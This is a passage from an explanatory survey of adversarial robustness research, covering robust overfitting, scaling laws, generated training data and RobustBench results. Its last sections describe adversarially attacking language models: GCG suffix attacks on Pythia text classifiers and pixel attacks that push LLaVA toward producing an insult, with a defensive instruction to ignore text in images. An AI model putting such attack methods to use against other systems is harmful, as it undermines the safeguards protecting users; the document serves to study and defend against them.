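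Stevinson and colleagues then trained image classifiers on CIFAR-10 with a narrow layer just before the output. An attack that changed the prediction from truck to car also lowered the score for "horse" and raised the one for "ship". When the narrow layer had two numbers, the overlaps between class directions predicted these side effects with a correlation of 0.89. With ten numbers, one per class, the correlation fell to 0.16 but attacks still succeeded, so overlap between the classes in the final layer cannot be the main reason for them. The correlation also measures only how well overlap predicts an attack's effects on other classes, not how much of the vulnerability comes from superposition. Stevinson and colleagues claim that superposition is sufficient for adversarial examples, but not that it is necessary.

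If superposition is a major cause, the 2016 argument about complexity gains some support. Gorton and Lewis point out that superposition lets a network imitate a much larger one, so removing it to gain robustness reduces the network's capacity. The network would need more neurons to represent as many features without overlap.

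## What happens when models and datasets are made larger?

In theory, fitting noisy data smoothly takes about nd parameters, and robustness on new inputs can take exponentially more. These are worst-case results, so only experiments can show how much model size and data matter for real images.

Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, found early evidence that network size matters. They trained networks on attacked images instead of the originals. Their attack, projected gradient descent, starts at a random point within r of an image and takes repeated small steps that increase the training loss. Whenever a step leaves the allowed region, the attack moves the image back to the region's edge.

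The MNIST experiments used a series of networks, each twice the size of the last, starting with one that had 2 and 4 filters in its two convolutional layers. Even the small networks could learn to classify ordinary digits, but under adversarial training at r = 0.3 they predicted the same digit for every image. No attack can change such a prediction, but it is right only about 10% of the time. Larger networks learned under adversarial training, and their loss on attacked images kept falling as they grew. A network with 32 and 64 filters classified 89.3% of digits correctly under the strongest attack. On CIFAR-10, a network with layers ten times as wide as the standard version classified 45.8% of attacked images correctly at r = 8/255.

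Mądry and colleagues use a drawing to explain why larger networks are needed. A straight line separates two groups of points, but not the squares that contain everything within r of each point. A boundary that separates the squares has to wind between them. This supports the 2016 advice to use a richer class, but the collapse of the small networks does not prove that they could not represent a robust rule, since training may have failed to find one.

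Making networks larger did little to protect them from attacks without the right training. Larger networks trained on ordinary images resisted single-step attacks somewhat better, but networks trained this way fail completely under strong attacks. RobustBench, a public ranking of defences, includes an ordinary CIFAR-10 network with about 37 million parameters for comparison. That network classifies 94.8% of unaltered images correctly and 0.0% under attack.

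### Larger networks help, longer training hurts

Engineers often train ordinary networks for as long as they can, because test error rarely gets worse. Rice, Wong and Kolter (2020), in *Overfitting in adversarially robust deep learning*, found that adversarial training behaves differently. Partway through, the robust error on test images reaches a minimum and then rises, while the robust error on training images keeps falling. They called this "robust overfitting" and measured it on four datasets in the maximum norm:

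| Dataset | Attack radius | Lowest robust error | Robust error at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| SVHN | 8/255 | 39.0% | 45.6% |
| CIFAR-10 | 8/255 | 43.2% | 51.4% |
| CIFAR-100 | 8/255 | 71.9% | 78.6% |
| ImageNet | 4/255 | 62.7% | 85.5% |

Some apparent progress in training methods came from stopping training at the right moment. The published robust error of TRADES on CIFAR-10 was 43.4%, but it rose to 50.6% when Rice and colleagues let the training finish. Plain adversarial training, stopped at its best point, did as well as TRADES. Engineers can find that point using held-out training images instead of test images. In one experiment, 1,000 of them were enough to come within 0.2 percentage points of the lowest error.

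Nakkiran and colleagues' measure of effective model complexity increases with both network size and training time. Rice and colleagues found that these two have opposite effects on robust error. When they widened a network, its robust error followed the double-descent curve, and the widest networks did best. But at every width, robust error rose again if training went on too long.

They also tried the usual remedies for overfitting, such as penalising large weights and masking or blending the training images, but none clearly improved on early stopping. Adding 500,000 images that an ordinary classifier had labelled did, reducing the lowest robust error of a ResNet-18 from 46.7% to 40.2%.

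### Settings where more data does harm

*Unique properties of adversarially trained linear classifiers on Gaussian data* (Hayes, 2020) summarises two theoretical papers from 2020 which found that more data can also worsen the results of adversarial training. Both papers study linear classifiers for two normally distributed classes. Chen and colleagues proved that the difference in test error between an adversarially trained classifier and an ordinary one can grow as the amount of training data increases, sometimes without ever shrinking again. Min and colleagues found that, depending on the attack radius, the adversarially trained classifier's test error can fall steadily, fall, rise and fall again, or fall and then keep rising.

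The example of two normal distributions with means of +1 and −1 shows how this can happen. Suppose the classifier predicts from the sign of w·x, and training may choose any w between −1 and 1. With the simple loss that both papers use, the average training loss under attack is

−w·m + r|w|,

where m is the average of the training inputs after reversing the sign of those from class 0. The best choice is w = 1 if m is above r and w = −1 if m is below −r. Otherwise it is w = 0, which leaves the classifier guessing.

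Let r be 1.2. With a lot of data, m is close to 1, so training returns w = 0. With a few examples, m often exceeds 1.2 by chance, and training returns the ideal rule. The average ordinary error therefore rises from 36% with one example to 45% with 25 and 49% with 100.

Only ordinary accuracy falls here. At this radius an attacker can make the two classes identical, so under attack no rule beats guessing and the ideal rule does worse. More data brings the learner closer to the most robust rule, which is useless on natural inputs.

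Hayes doubts that such results carry over to neural networks. When gradient descent trains the same linear classifier, w keeps crossing zero but is positive more often than negative. In Hayes's one-dimensional experiment, the classifier reached 84.06% accuracy even at r = 20, close to the highest possible 84.13%. An attack that large makes every training example look mislabelled, and a network trained on CIFAR-10 under comparable conditions did not learn.

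### Added photographs and generated images

Extra training data has greatly improved robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 at the usual attack radius. Carmon and colleagues (2019) pioneered the use of unlabelled photographs that Rice and colleagues later tested. The Carmon network has a robust accuracy of 59.5% on RobustBench, which measures it with AutoAttack, a fixed set of four attacks. TRADES, also from 2019, has 53.1% with a somewhat larger network and no extra images.

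Later teams replaced the photographs with generated images. Gowal and colleagues (2021) added 100 million of these and reached 66.1%. Zekai Wang and colleagues (2023) used 50 million images from a better generator and reached 70.7%.

RobustBench does not count generated images as extra data, because the generators learned from CIFAR-10's own 50,000 training images. Those images must therefore have contained enough information for a much more robust boundary than adversarial training had produced from them directly. This weakens the explanation that the 2018 gap between training and test images on CIFAR-10 arose because the dataset is too small. A learner may need many examples, but a generator trained on the existing photographs may be able to supply them.

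The ranking also lets us compare networks of different sizes that the same team trained by the same method. The larger network in each row has 267 million parameters. The smaller one has about 46 million in the first row and 37 million in the others.

| Method | Added images | Smaller network | Larger network |
|---|---|---|---|
| LAS-AT (2022) | none | 56.3% | 57.6% |
| Gowal and colleagues (2020) | photographs | 62.8% | 65.9% |
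| Rebuffi and colleagues (2021) | 1 million generated | 60.7% | 64.2% |
| Gowal and colleagues (2021) | 100 million generated | 63.4% | 66.1% |

Making the network six or seven times as large adds 1.3 points without extra images and about 3 points with them. Increasing model size therefore seems to help more when there is more data, as expected from the 2016 argument. The comparison is rough because each team tuned its own method. However, the benefit of size was no greater with 100 million generated images than with one million.

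Extra data made a larger difference than network size. In 2020, Gowal and colleagues also trained the 267-million-parameter network without the extra photographs. Its robust accuracy was 57.1%, almost nine points lower than with them, and its ordinary accuracy was 85.3% instead of 91.1%.

Training methods have mattered about as much as model and dataset size. On RobustBench, the 46-million-parameter network that Mądry and colleagues trained has a robust accuracy of 44.0%. By 2024, another team had reached 57.3% with a network of the same design and no added images. Part of that gain probably comes from stopping training before robust overfitting sets in.

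### Scaling laws and a predicted ceiling

Leaderboard entries differ in many ways at once, but Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024) varied model size and data systematically in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*. They trained eight networks with 6 million to 316 million parameters on 5 million to 100 million generated CIFAR-10 images, using seven generator settings of different quality. Each network trained on almost every image only once, so memorising repeated examples could not explain the results.

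They fitted the test loss, a mixture of ordinary and robust loss, with a formula of the form

A/p^a + B/n^b + E.

The first term shrinks as the model grows, and the second shrinks as the dataset grows. E is the loss that would remain with unlimited model size and data. In these fits, better images lower E and change how much each additional image helps.

Training compute is proportional to the number of parameters, p, times the number of images, n, so for a fixed budget a larger model means fewer images. With good images, the optimal p under the formula grows as the budget to the power 0.48, and the optimal n as the budget to the power 0.52. Ten times the compute therefore calls for about 3.0 times as many parameters and 3.3 times as many images. According to a separate fit, when the images are poor, extra compute is better used on larger models than on more data.

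By this standard, the 267-million-parameter network of Zekai Wang and colleagues was too large for the number of images it was trained on. Bartoldson and colleagues used the same amount of compute to train a 79-million-parameter network on more images. Its robust accuracy was 71.6%, about one percentage point higher. They then trained a larger network on 500 million examples, including 300 million different generated images, and reached 73.7%.

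The fitted curves level off near 90%, even with unlimited compute and perfect generated images. Matching people would take about 10³⁰ operations, roughly a billion times what the record network needed. The exact numbers are unreliable because they come from extrapolating the curves far beyond the experiments. But the curves suggest that simply enlarging the networks and datasets of 2024 would be an impractical way to get close to human performance.

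To examine the record network's remaining errors, Bartoldson and colleagues had three team members and GPT-4 classify the 2,629 attacked images that had fooled it. The people's average accuracy was 90.5%, assuming they would have classified the other 7,371 test images correctly. The team counted 727 of the 2,629 images as invalid because at most one of the four judges had named the right object and no person had done so with high confidence. Some of the invalid images showed no recognisable object. In 39% of the 727, most of the people made the same wrong choice as the network. With the invalid images excluded, the network's robust accuracy was 79.5% and the people's was 96.5%.

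The close match between the human score and the predicted ceiling may be partly a coincidence. The study used only three human judges, and the attack targeted the network, not them. The judges also made mistakes on the unaltered versions of these images, though fewer. Even so, the study casts doubt on the usual definition of robust error, which assumes that an image's label stays fixed. At r = 8/255, this assumption seems to fail for about 7% of test images. A network with 100% robust accuracy would have to label some images as horses when people see another animal.

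This also limits what one can conclude from the wide separation Yang and colleagues measured between CIFAR-10 classes. An attacked image can be far from every photograph of a frog and still look like a frog to people.

### Where the benchmarks stand

Nearly all of this progress came before 2025. In April 2026, the highest robust accuracy for CIFAR-10 on RobustBench was still 73.7%. MeanSparse, a modified version of the network that reached this figure, scores 75.3% against AutoAttack but only 73.1% against attacks adapted to it. Because of such differences, RobustBench welcomes adapted attacks and reports the best known robust accuracy next to the AutoAttack score. For CIFAR-100, the best known robust accuracy on RobustBench is 42.7%.

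*VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026), a July 2026 survey of 186 models on RobustBench, lists 62.1% as the highest score for ImageNet at r = 4/255. This score also belongs to a MeanSparse model and comes from AutoAttack alone, so adapted attacks might lower it. The newest model in the survey dates from 2024.

Of the 30 ImageNet models, 29 used no additional training data, so progress on this dataset has come mainly from the networks and how they were trained. *Revisiting Adversarial Training at Scale* (Wang, 2024) points to larger models such as Swin-L, the network used in the highest-scoring model.

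Bunzel's main concern is how much less accurate robust models are than ordinary ones on unaltered images. For 41 of the CIFAR-10 models, Bunzel could find the accuracy of an ordinarily trained network of the same design. The robust versions were on average 7.9 points less accurate. On ImageNet the difference was 8.5 points. The gap has narrowed over time. The average accuracy of robust CIFAR-10 models rose from 87.0% for those from 2019 to 91.4% for those from 2024, but the best ordinary model has 99.5%.

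### Large vision models without a worst-case attacker

The networks on these benchmarks are small compared with widely used vision models. Zimmerli, Aczel and colleagues (2025) tested 36 such models, trained on 1.2 million to 22 billion images, in *The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness*. They measured attack success, the share of correctly classified images that a model gets wrong once the images are altered. It fell by 3.2 percentage points for every tenfold increase in training images and by 13.4 points for every tenfold increase in parameters. By their formula for dataset size, attack success falls from 36% at 1.2 million images to 23% at 22 billion.

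These slopes don't separate the effects of model size and training data, because models trained on more data also tended to be larger (correlation 0.59). Comparisons within a family are more informative. Among versions of CLIP, a model that learns from captioned images, those with the same design almost always did better with more data. In DINOv2, a family trained on a curated collection of unlabeled images, larger versions did better, and the largest had the lowest attack success of any model, 10.3%. Two SigLIP models did almost as well but used about 155 times as much data, so the choice of images and the training method also matter.

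These tests don't measure robust error, because nobody searched for the worst change to each image. They are mostly random perturbations, masks of coloured shapes, blurring and other corruptions, and changes of artistic style. Some of these changes are much larger than 8/255, but a model can withstand them and still fail against an attacker who uses its gradients, as with the linear classifiers that withstand random noise.

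Zimmerli and colleagues also trained three ResNet-50 networks on masked images. The networks learned to handle masks of other shapes, but not masks in new colours. More training on one kind of change may therefore do little to help a network handle another.

### The cost of robustness in text classifiers

For text, the best evidence on model size comes from Pythia, a family of language models trained on the same 300 billion tokens. Howe and colleagues turned eight sizes of Pythia into classifiers for tasks such as spam detection, trained them adversarially and published the results. Canale (2026) reanalysed their data in *Toward Alignment Scaling Laws*, using a method and decision rule registered in advance.

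The classifiers had from 7.6 million to 2.6 billion parameters. In each round of adversarial training, an attack called GCG searched for added text that changed the prediction on 200 training examples. The classifier then trained on a mixture of clean and attacked examples. Canale added up the compute for both steps until a stronger version of the attack succeeded on at most 10% of test examples at two consecutive checks. The classifier also had to keep its ordinary accuracy within two points.

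For spam, all 16 runs reached the target. The compute they needed grew as p^0.60, where p is the number of parameters, with a 95% interval for the exponent of 0.42 to 0.78. The largest model has about 340 times as many parameters as the smallest, so it needed about 33 times as much compute. But pretraining compute grows in proportion to p, so the compute needed for robustness fell from about 0.3% of pretraining compute for the smallest model to 0.03% for the largest. The larger models needed fewer training examples, but each example took more compute.

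The training procedure changed with model size, so the trend does not isolate the effect of size. The smallest model trained for up to 60 rounds and the largest for 5, and the attacks used in training strengthened more slowly for small models. Canale notes that this probably inflated the cost for small models and made the exponent too low. Only the four smallest models had the same procedure, and their results are too uncertain to show the effect of size, with an interval of −0.37 to 0.87.

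Changing the training attack had a clear effect. When the classifiers were trained against random tokens instead of GCG, no model of any size reached the target on any of the four tasks. Even in the best cases for the classifiers, GCG still succeeded on 15% to 35% of examples.

Howe and colleagues' own conclusions were more mixed. Zimmerli and colleagues report that larger language models were not consistently more robust without specific training. For a model of fixed size, more compute helped the attacker more than the defender. Larger models made better use of adversarial training, which might eventually shift the advantage to the defender. Canale's result agrees with the last point, but it measures the resources needed to resist an attack with a fixed number of steps. An attacker who adds steps as models grow could increase the resources needed.

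### Computation after training

A defender can also use more compute when the model is in use, for example by letting it reason longer before it answers. Zaremba and colleagues (2025) found that longer reasoning protects language models against many text attacks. It helped much less against altered images, where the attack success rate on one OpenAI model fell only from 46% to 39%.

In *Get Rich or Die Scaling*, McDonald, Lei and colleagues (2025) argue that extra computation helps only if a model can already interpret the attacked input. They compared three versions of LLaVA, a model that answers questions about images: one with no adversarial training, one with a little and one with a lot. Each had to describe an image while an attacker changed the pixels to make it produce an insult. The researchers measured the attacker's loss after 100 steps, where a higher loss means the attack is further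 from success. Adding an instruction to ignore any text in the image raised this loss from 13.5 to 21.2 for the most robust version. For the version without adversarial training, the loss fell from 6.4 to 2.9, so the instruction gave no protection.
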